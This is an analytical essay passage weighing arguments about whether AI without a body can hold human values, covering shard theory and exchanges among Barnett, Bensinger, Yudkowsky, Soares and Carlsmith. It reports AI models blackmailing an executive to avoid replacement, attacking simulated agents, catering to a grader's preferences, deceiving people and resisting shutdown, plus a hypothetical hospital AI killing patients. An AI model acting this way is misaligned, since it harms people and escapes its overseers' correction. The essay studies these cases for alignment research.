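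Most people who fear powerful AI think it could want power as a means rather than for its own sake, since almost any task is easier with more resources and nobody in the way. Heylighen replies that no AI could list everything that might get in its way, from earthquakes to nesting birds, and that language models avoid such endless searches by considering only steps that seem plausible and acceptable. This is a fair reply to the idea of an AI that tries to remove every possible obstacle, but it is less convincing when a single obstacle is obvious. The model that played the email assistant Alex didn't need to list every possible obstacle to think of blackmailing the executive who planned to replace it.

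### "Killing innocent people is"

Heylighen's reassurance about language models also depends on the claim that they learn values from text along with facts, so their answers are ethical by default. For example, given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong" rather than "OK", because people rarely write the latter.

The completion clearly shows knowledge of what people condemn. It also shows a narrow disposition to write a certain kind of sentence. As with the nurse and the scammer, the sentence depends on whose words the model is predicting, and a warlord in a novel might call the killing "the price of victory". Later training may make the assistant condemn killing consistently, but that is a different disposition from refusing to take part in it. GPT-4o would presumably have completed Heylighen's sentence with a condemnation,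 yet it attacked the other agent in most of Masumori and Ikegami's trials with the standard prompt. Those victims were simulated, so the attacks are weak evidence of how it would treat people, but the sentence completion isn't strong evidence either.

Heylighen argues that knowledge and values can't be separated in a model, because values determine what it treats as relevant. A model asked about a sick child mentions the fever and ignores the colour of the curtains. This requires information about what matters to people, but the indifferent doctor has that information too and would also ask about the fever, perhaps to make an accurate diagnosis for a research paper.

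A model can lack drives and still be guided by its learned values. A drive, in Heylighen's sense, comes from a system's own need to keep going. A learned preference can steer behaviour without that need, as when a well-trained model habitually comforts distressed users. Heylighen calls what models have "acquired preferences" and what organisms have "inherent values".

It is harder to say that the guidance is reliable. Heylighen thinks that acquired preferences lack the persistence that bodies give to biological values. Human text also records human selfishness, including the coups and poisonings he mentions as examples of the drive to dominate, and many stories in which people do terrible things to survive. If models acquire people's kindness by predicting text, they can acquire people's ruthlessness the same way. Heylighen could reply that a model acting ruthlessly is only imitating someone,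 but the same would be true of a model acting kindly.

He doesn't think absorbed values are enough in practice, so he wants developers to add guardrails, test them by trying to make models misbehave, and retrain models that do. One of his examples is an AI that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss. His advice is sensible, but it means developers can't rely on the values in the text alone.

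### Shared problems and different answers

Cruz expects bodies to produce shared morality by putting AIs in the same situation as people. Resources are finite, nobody can flourish fully without cooperating, and everyone relies on tools and knowledge that others have built up. An AI in this situation has to take other agents into account, which raises questions of fairness and reciprocity.

But agents in the same situation can take one another into account in very different ways. Cruz says that two agents who need the same resource might divide it, change their goals, fight or deceive each other. When Masumori and Ikegami's agents faced this problem, different models shared, attacked or did neither. Cruz expects AIs' values to vary no more than people's do, but the human range includes tyrants, and an AI might have far more power than any tyrant had.

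This situation may also not require a body. Programs that share limited computing power have to divide it or compete for it, and AI agents already work in teams and use tools that people built. Cruz accepts that a simulated body in a virtual world would be enough, which makes the requirement easier to meet but leaves less for a physical body to contribute.

Cruz adds that an AI whose goals were too alien would not seem truly intelligent to people. He considers dogs intelligent in an important way because they fit so well into human social life, even though parrots and dolphins outperform them on many tests. People may well use the word "intelligent" this way, but an AI that could win a war or design a virus would be just as dangerous whether or not people called it intelligent.

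Human bodies also raise a problem for alignment, because an AI that followed only what people say they want could harm them. A body fights infections, destroys cells that could become cancers and regulates its blood sugar, mostly without the person noticing. People's wishes can also conflict with what their bodies need, as when someone with anorexia refuses food.

This is a reason to include bodily health among the things an AI should protect, so it concerns what to align the AI with, not how to motivate it. A surgical robot could monitor every organ and still give the readings no weight. The AI could also learn about these needs without having a body. People have always had immune systems, but they learned how immunity works through medical research.

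### Strength, persistence and content

A vulnerable body would probably add to an AI's motivation mainly by giving it needs of its own, such as keeping its battery charged or its joints intact. Those needs wouldn't make it care about anyone else. In the food-sharing experiments, concern for others came from a term the researchers added. That term could refer to a person's hunger as easily as to another robot's battery, and it doesn't require a physical body, since the agents' "bodies" were numbers in a program.

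Designers can adjust the strength of the concern in the same way. In Sanyal's one-step game, the possessor ate the food when its partner's distress had a weight of 0.90 and passed it at 0.95. Designers could also increase an AI's concern for people by rewarding it for helping them, without first making it worry about itself.

A body might do more to help an AI's values persist. A language model's behaviour can change with the character it plays, but a robot's battery runs down at the same rate whether it is playing a nurse or a scammer. If designers tied a person's wellbeing to such an internal signal, the AI's concern for that person might survive changes of role and topic better than a habit learned from text. As Kadambi and colleagues note, nobody has yet given models that handle text and images internal needs in the biological sense, so there is no direct evidence on this.

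The comparison with a battery is also imperfect because a robot can measure its own charge directly but has to estimate how a person feels. Sanyal's agent stopped helping when it received false information about its partner, and a more capable agent might learn to produce such information itself. If the agent's distress depends on how unhappy a patient looks, it could relieve that distress by treating the patient, persuading the patient to smile, or looking away. The agents in these experiments had few opportunities for these tricks because their partner was simulated and couldn't act.

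An AI's own needs can also compete with its concern for others. A robot with a strong drive to stay charged has a reason to leave a patient in the middle of the night, which a robot that doesn't mind running out of power would not have. Designers could give the patient's needs more weight than the robot's, but they would then be relying on that weighting, not the robot's vulnerability, to keep it at the bedside.

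## How does confusing the two distort the debate over shard theory's optimism?

The optimism associated with shard theory starts from people. A baby's reward circuits respond to simple signals such as sugar, warmth and pain, yet many babies grow up to care about honesty and about strangers. If rewards as rough as these can produce decent people, training might produce decent AI systems. The argument has three steps:

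1. Human values form from crude reward signals, which don't represent the things people end up valuing.
2. AI training resembles human learning in the ways that matter for forming values.
3. So training can plausibly give AI systems acceptable values.

The "acceptable" outcome is a modest one, since the overview *Shard Theory* claims only that partial success is possible. An AI might pick up a few shards that favour human welfare alongside a lot of "random alien nonsense". As the shards became more sophisticated, they would bargain with one another, and the few human-friendly ones would represent people's interests. Those shards might win only a small share of what the AI controlled, but a very powerful AI might control so much that even a small share would be worth a great deal.

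Getting some human-friendly shard into an AI may be fairly easy. According to the overview, reward strengthens every computation that helps earn it, so developers mainly have to make sure the one they want helps earn reward during training. A nursing robot rewarded when patients recovered would probably develop a computation that detects pain, because detecting pain helps patients recover. It would probably develop others too, such as one that favors tidy charts.

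It is less clear whether the pain shard would keep its influence. The overview expects sophisticated shards to work around simple ones with conflicting aims, so a habit of responding to groans might lose to a shard that plans ahead to keep charts tidy. It also expects shards to agree on common rules that suit each of them in familiar situations, but leaves open what those rules would imply in unfamiliar ones. A robot with a vulnerable body would also have this problem of value robustness.

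### Where the embodiment objection applies

The two readings of "it has no body" challenge different parts of the claim that AI training resembles human learning. A shard can respond only to something the network represents, so an AI first needs concepts such as pain and welfare. If a system without a body can't acquire those concepts, reward can't teach it to care about pain or welfare. Reward must also make those concepts influence the AI's decisions. If only hunger, pain and other bodily signals can do that, an AI could have every relevant concept and still be indifferent to pain and welfare.

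Neither reading challenges the claim about people. Someone who thinks human values need a body will usually agree that they grew out of bodily rewards. (Miller and Byrnes do question how crude the inborn rewards are, but that is a different dispute.)

In the essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Nora Belrose wrote that developers are an AI's innate reward system. Belrose later explained that developers directly adjust the network's circuitry, as inborn reward does in a brain. This is a good answer to the claim that a machine can have no substitute for reward circuits, but it doesn't show that developers know which adjustments would produce concern for people. Byrnes thinks that human kindness depends on an inborn reward function and that nobody yet knows what that function is. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he also argues that almost all of their essay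 would stop applying if developers started training AI differently.

People who confuse the two readings can easily talk past each other. An optimist points out that a language model explains hunger very well, a critic replies that it has never been hungry, and both think they have won. Both sides also make several bad inferences because of this confusion.

### "It has no body, so it cannot grasp human values"

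These words are a reconstruction of a common argument, not a quotation. Kadambi and colleagues' ambiguous remark about "knowing need" comes close to it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because having a body is only one way to learn about bodies. GPT-4's ratings of how good or bad things are closely matched people's. Text leaves out some details of bodily sensation, but a system could miss those and still know that torture is terrible for the victim.

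Human values also include privacy, fair trials and keeping promises, which are hard to trace to particular bodily states. This fits Millidge's view, in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), that human values are mainly linguistic concepts.

Pessimists also have good reason to avoid this inference. Suppose a critic says that language models are dangerous because they can't understand suffering. Every time a new model writes something perceptive about grief, the critic's case looks weaker, even though nobody has learned anything about what motivates the model. A dangerous AI might also understand suffering extremely well, just as a torturer has to know what hurts.

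### "It feels no pain, so nothing can anchor its values"

This argument, also a reconstruction, confuses felt quality with motivational anchoring. Language models may feel nothing, but the late version of o3 still acted on its representation of its grader's preferences, and Yoshida and Man's coupled agents kept their partners fed. Something these systems represented affected what they did, whether or not they felt anything.

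Pain serves a useful function in people, though, which raises the question of what would serve that function in a machine. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) discusses whether progress in AI should make people more optimistic about alignment. In a comment on the post, Thoth Hermes pointed out that someone without pain receptors who touches a hot stove will get a far worse burn than someone with them, and compared this to the loss function, the formula that scores a network's errors in training.

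The comparison holds only partly, because the loss function, like a low reward, changes only what a network does later. After training, a model halfway through a cruel reply gets no such signal and has only the dispositions it acquired in training.

A better version of the objection would therefore start from Pope's point that people's reward circuits keep supervising them for life. That version concerns how robust a model's values are more than whether it can have any. Developers could respond by continuing to train the model or by having another system monitor its replies, and neither requires the model to feel pain.

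### "It learns as a brain does, so it will value what people value"

Optimists are the ones tempted by this inference, which leaves out the reward. It too is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have stated it so plainly. A commenter in a discussion with Byrnes came close, arguing that if the human reward function is easy to learn or write down, other reward functions would probably work just as well.

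Suppose two identical networks learn by the same rule to run a simulated hospital. One gets reward when patients recover, and the other gets reward when beds become free. Both will learn what a patient is, how infections spread and which drugs are lethal in large doses. The network rewarded for free beds may learn to kill patients with those drugs, and nothing in the learning rule would stop it.

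Shard theory itself doesn't make this mistake. *Shard Theory* describes the whole research programme as an attempt to work out which values result from which reinforcement schedules (which events the developers reward, and when). There would be little to work out if every schedule led to human values, so the optimist has to say something about which rewards would produce them. *Shard Theory* says that most of this science doesn't exist yet.

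Byrnes thinks the choice of reward matters enormously. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces several human intuitions to what he calls Approval Reward, an inborn reward tied to other people's approval. One is that it's normal and good for a person's goals to change over the years. People find this obvious, but researchers who expect alignment to be hard don't think it would be natural for an AI.

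Byrnes proposes Approval Reward partly to explain away the reassuring observation that people and language models don't act like psychopaths all the time. If ordinary decency depends on a particular reward, the existence of decent people is little evidence that an AI trained with a different one will be decent. This objection doesn't depend on whether the AI has a body, though, since programmers could write their own version of Approval Reward if they knew how it worked.

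Supporters of shard theory answer that this is exactly why people are worth studying. In the discussion of "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment", an essay in the *Shard Theory* series, a critic said that people treat one another well partly because they have roughly equal power, and that they treat animals much worse. A defender replied that some people do come to care about animals for their own sake, and that researchers should find out how. What they learn could also apply to systems far more powerful than people, just as the aerodynamics that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes.

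The reply is reasonable as a research plan. It gives a reason to expect that some combination of reward and experience would produce concern for weaker beings, but developers would still have to find out which one.

### "It describes human values well, so it holds them"

A commenter on Barnett's post argued that if a model can tell us what human values are, giving it those values shouldn't be much harder: "Finding the target and acquiring the target should have the same or similar difficulty". The indifferent doctor shows why this doesn't follow. The doctor can describe the patient's interests better than the patient can, but doesn't care about them.

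Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI that reasons badly about biochemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, so training it to do well at almost anything pushes it towards true beliefs. But an AI that doesn't care about human welfare need not be any worse at astrophysics. Developers therefore have to aim for good preferences directly, because general ability doesn't automatically bring them.

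A commenter called 1a3orn objected that this depends on what developers put into training. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, then training penalizes wrong preferences as much as false beliefs, because the loss function determines which errors are penalized.

Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose developers want it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it really wants to calculate digits of pi but believes that making diamonds will serve that goal better for now. It will make just as many diamonds as an AI that wants diamonds, so training wouldn't favour either. 1a3orn still wasn't convinced, because feedback gets more detailed as an AI learns. For instance, if a model learned never to lie but hadn't learned that lying to Nazis is acceptable, training could penalise it for not lying in that case and so refine the principle.

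The experiments on o3 give some support to both of them. Reward training changed what the model gave weight to, so it can affect preferences. But the model came to give more weight to the grader's wishes, and acting on those often earns the same reward as acting out of concern for users. This is a small-scale version of the diamond problem. The experiments aren't a fair test of 1a3orn's proposal, though, because o3 had not yet had any safety training.

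### What Barnett claimed

Matthew Barnett rejects the same inference, though his post is sometimes taken for an example of it. He accepts that an AI can understand human values without caring about them, and he doesn't argue that GPT-4 cares. He writes about what MIRI researchers called value identification, which means having a function that developers can use to judge how good or bad any outcome is. An AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily give developers such a function, since it might lie about those values or say nothing.

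MIRI's researchers described this as a hard problem. In Yudkowsky's example, you wish for your mother to be out of a burning building, and a machine grants the wish by blowing the building up. Pope's example of the friend's mother is similar. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares thought this was fairly realistic, because the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

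Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 mostly does what people mean and gives sensible answers to ethical questions in text that anyone can read. He expected developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. They would still have to make an AI act on the answer. But he thought getting such an answer, one part of the alignment problem, had turned out to be easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested, and that they should become more optimistic.

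The argument had become confused with a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care", from the title of an essay by Bensinger. People generally use it to mean that an AI could know what its makers want and not be moved by it. Barnett instead reads the essay as describing a genie that cares too much about the exact goal its makers wrote down and doesn't care what they meant.

Barnett quotes a passage from Bensinger that supports this reading. Bensinger asks why programmers can't tell a young AI to adopt good values as soon as it's clever enough to understand them. He answers that they would have to write the instruction in code before the machine could understand the words. Language models, by contrast, learn what the words mean before developers train them to follow instructions. That removes one obstacle but doesn't settle whether a model will care about good values.

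### The replies to Barnett

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had described the hidden complexity of wishes to argue that if human values are complicated, something complicated has to get into the AI's preferences, which is harder and riskier than getting something simple in. He said better predictions don't accomplish this, and compared them to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if such a machine could work. Barnett answered that he had explicitly denied attributing the view about prediction to anyone at MIRI.

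Yudkowsky also doubts that a superintelligence should have ordinary human morality. He would prefer it to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction, or to avoid having large effects on the world. He wrote that these values aren't in the training data, because people don't have them. Another commenter replied that they are, because people write about them. Both could be right, since text can teach a model what corrigibility is even if it contains few examples of anyone who is moved by it.

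Soares said that the hard part of specifying values had always been picking out goals that would still be good when a very powerful AI pursued them with all its ability, rather than knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. People's answers to everyday dilemmas don't pick out such goals. When Barnett asked whether any human could, Soares replied that sufficiently careful people could if they were allowed to do it indirectly. He also thinks that choosing the goal is less than a fifth of the whole problem, and that most of the rest is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal.

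Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early, but he asked how that would help. People can already make human-level moral judgements, so a machine has to offer more than that.

One answer is that developers can use the machine's judgement during training, at a scale no group of people could match. Another commenter, Stephen McAleese, noted that in one well-known method, developers build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and adding an output that gives a single score. The reward model starts with whatever the language model had learned about people, so knowledge of human values in one network can shape what another is inclined to do. Barnett's point matters more if developers can use that knowledge this way, although the network in training may learn to pursue high scores instead of those values.

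A further comment explained why better understanding might not make good values more likely. As an AI's world model improves, it takes less extra information to point to any goal within it, including the bad ones. Suppose training favours goals that are easy to point to, so that each extra bit of information halves a goal's chances. The numbers below are invented.

| | Bits to point to human welfare | Bits to point to the grader's approval | How much likelier the grader's approval is |
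|---|---|---|---|
| Poor world model | 40 | 30 | 1,024 times |
| Good world model | 15 | 5 | 1,024 times |

The AI with the good world model can represent human welfare much more easily, but it is no more likely to end up with welfare as its goal instead of the grader's approval. That would change only if learning about the world made welfare easier to point to by more than it did for rival goals. The table can't show whether this happens, which is an empirical question.

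Some participants questioned whether predicting and caring were as distinct as the others assumed. One, who suspects that shard theory describes language models well, asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. The challenge is fair, because training a network on prediction doesn't determine how it works inside. Vojta Kovarik went further and said that current models do care about people's preferences. He thinks the real problem is getting powerful AIs to care robustly, without competing aims or the caring breaking down under pressure. He would be more optimistic, for example, if nobody could trick a model into ignoring its safety training, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

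Part of this dispute is about what people at MIRI believed years ago, which Barnett says matters less than what they argue now. He is right that developers no longer have to write down everything a person would care about in a burning building, but his critics are right that we can infer little from this about what an AI would do with a great deal of power. The phrase "specifying values" is ambiguous between knowing values and being moved by them. Barnett uses it to mean providing a source of judgements that developers can consult, while Soares uses it to mean providing a goal that is safe to hand to a superintelligence.

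### Do concepts learned early become motives?

Soares makes the motivational worry more concrete in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. He expects an AI to predict easily what people want, and to care about things that match it in the narrow conditions of training. He thinks the match will fail once the AI becomes more capable and its circumstances change. He compares this with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them a taste for sex and rich food. Their descendants understood how reproduction works but still invented birth control and ice cream, because their tastes had matched reproductive success only under older conditions.

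The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), sees an important difference between AI training and natural selection. Natural selection couldn't have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had a concept of it, but language models have to understand "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty" very early. Carlsmith accepts that a model could know what these words mean without being moved by them. But he argues that having such concepts so early makes them more likely to end up structuring the model's motives.

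This argument is more careful than "it describes human values well, so it holds them", because it is only meant to show that a probability is higher. It also fits shard theory, according to which reward can strengthen only what a network already represents.

A commenter on the essay disputed the word "early", because what a model learns first may not last. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion words and pieces of words. The commenter thinks that is more than enough training for a model to switch from a representation it learned first because it was easy to one that predicts text slightly better.

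The criticism is fair, but it may not weaken Carlsmith's argument much. The argument mainly depends on the concepts being there when developers begin to reward behaviour, which happens after the model has trained on nearly all of this text. It would be much weaker if the representations that predict best were unlike human concepts. Carlsmith points out that researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can recognise. He adds that this evidence is subject to serious selection effects, presumably because researchers are more likely to notice the recognisable ones.

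Carlsmith also has evidence from behaviour. Fairly simple training has given models decent conduct that carries over reasonably well to unfamiliar requests. When models do misbehave, for instance by deceiving people or resisting shutdown, they mostly seem to be pursuing aims that people can understand, such as finishing a task. He complains that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without counting good behaviour as evidence that it's easy. The o3 results are awkward for both sides, because wanting to please the grader is an aim people can understand but don't want models to have.

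Carlsmith is not confident that models are human-like underneath. He finds some of their written reasoning creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that people who fully understood current models would find their motives very strange. But he doesn't think safety requires motives like ours. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which he considers easier to achieve than an AI that anyone could trust to run the future alone. An image classifier can make mistakes no person would make and still be reliable enough to use. (Carlsmith was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote this, and said he was speaking only for himself.)

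A nursing robot might be safe without being moved by a patient's pain as a kind nurse is, provided it reliably refused to harm or deceive the patient. That refusal would still need motivational anchoring, because it has to affect the robot's choices when a harmful option would get the job done faster. But the refusal is a limit on the robot's own actions, so proponents of the embodiment objection would have to show that such a limit must come from having been hungry or hurt, which nobody has argued.

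Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about human concepts in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page whose title begins *If AIs are trained on human data*. Their reply begins "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They give the analogy of a million monkeys at typewriters, who are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* if someone corrects their typos, but still won't produce it.

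Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human concepts may become mixed into what drives an AI, but they expect the result to be a tangle of forces only loosely related to what people mean by "kindness". One of their examples is that AIs seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. They add that caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target, so even an AI that cared about something close to it would probably turn out badly for us.

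The monkey example shows that a chance can improve enormously and remain negligible, but not how small the chance is for AI. Monkeys type at random, whereas training repeatedly strengthens whatever earns reward, and its effect depends on the starting odds, as it did with the comforting replies. Nobody knows the starting odds for good motives. The chance of success also depends on how good the motives have to be, and Carlsmith asks for much less than Yudkowsky and Soares think is necessary.

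Their example of psychosis is more informative than the monkeys. A model trained on a lot of text about delusions can recognise one and encourage it anyway, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the painter when researchers steered it towards "loving". Such a model has plenty of knowledge, and its failure is one of motivation, or at least of habit.

### What would answer each objection

Some reasons for optimism or pessimism don't depend on either reading. In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Byrnes says he would still be pessimistic even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, because companies and countries compete and find it hard to coordinate. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects AIs that don't share human values to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people rather than overthrow governments by force. If he is right, an AI could be indifferent to people and still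 leave them better off.

The other arguments depend on what an AI knows, what moves it, or what it feels. The last column of the table shows whether each argument, if true, would count for or against optimism.

| Objection or argument | Kind of claim | Evidence that would help answer it | For or against optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a body, an AI can't learn what pain is | Semantic | Tests on unfamiliar cases, and checks for matching representations inside the model | Against, though most of the evidence so far contradicts it |
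| Nothing in training does the work of hunger and pain | Motivational | Changing a model's representation of a person's pain and seeing whether it helps more or less | Against, though o3's regard for its grader suggests that reward can do some of this work |
| An AI feels nothing | Felt quality | No agreed test | Neither, unless being moved requires feeling |
| An AI describes human values well | Semantic | Ethical questions that don't resemble its training text | Weakly for, since it removes one obstacle |
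| Developers can ask an AI which outcomes are good (Barnett) | Semantic, in a form developers can use | Comparing its answers with careful human judgement, including on plans for a very powerful AI | Modestly for |
| Reality corrects false beliefs but not bad preferences (Bensinger) | Motivational | Training that rewards good conduct in many settings, followed by tests where different motives lead to different choices | Against |
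| Human concepts are present early (Carlsmith) | Semantic, as a reason to expect a motivational result | Giving the same reward to models with and without those concepts and comparing their motives | For |
| What an AI cares about will stop matching what people want when conditions change (Soares) | Motivational, about robustness | Tests in new situations, with more power and after further training | Against |
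| Human kindness depends on a particular inborn reward (Byrnes) | Motivational | Identifying that reward and training systems with and without it | Against, until developers can write something that works as well |
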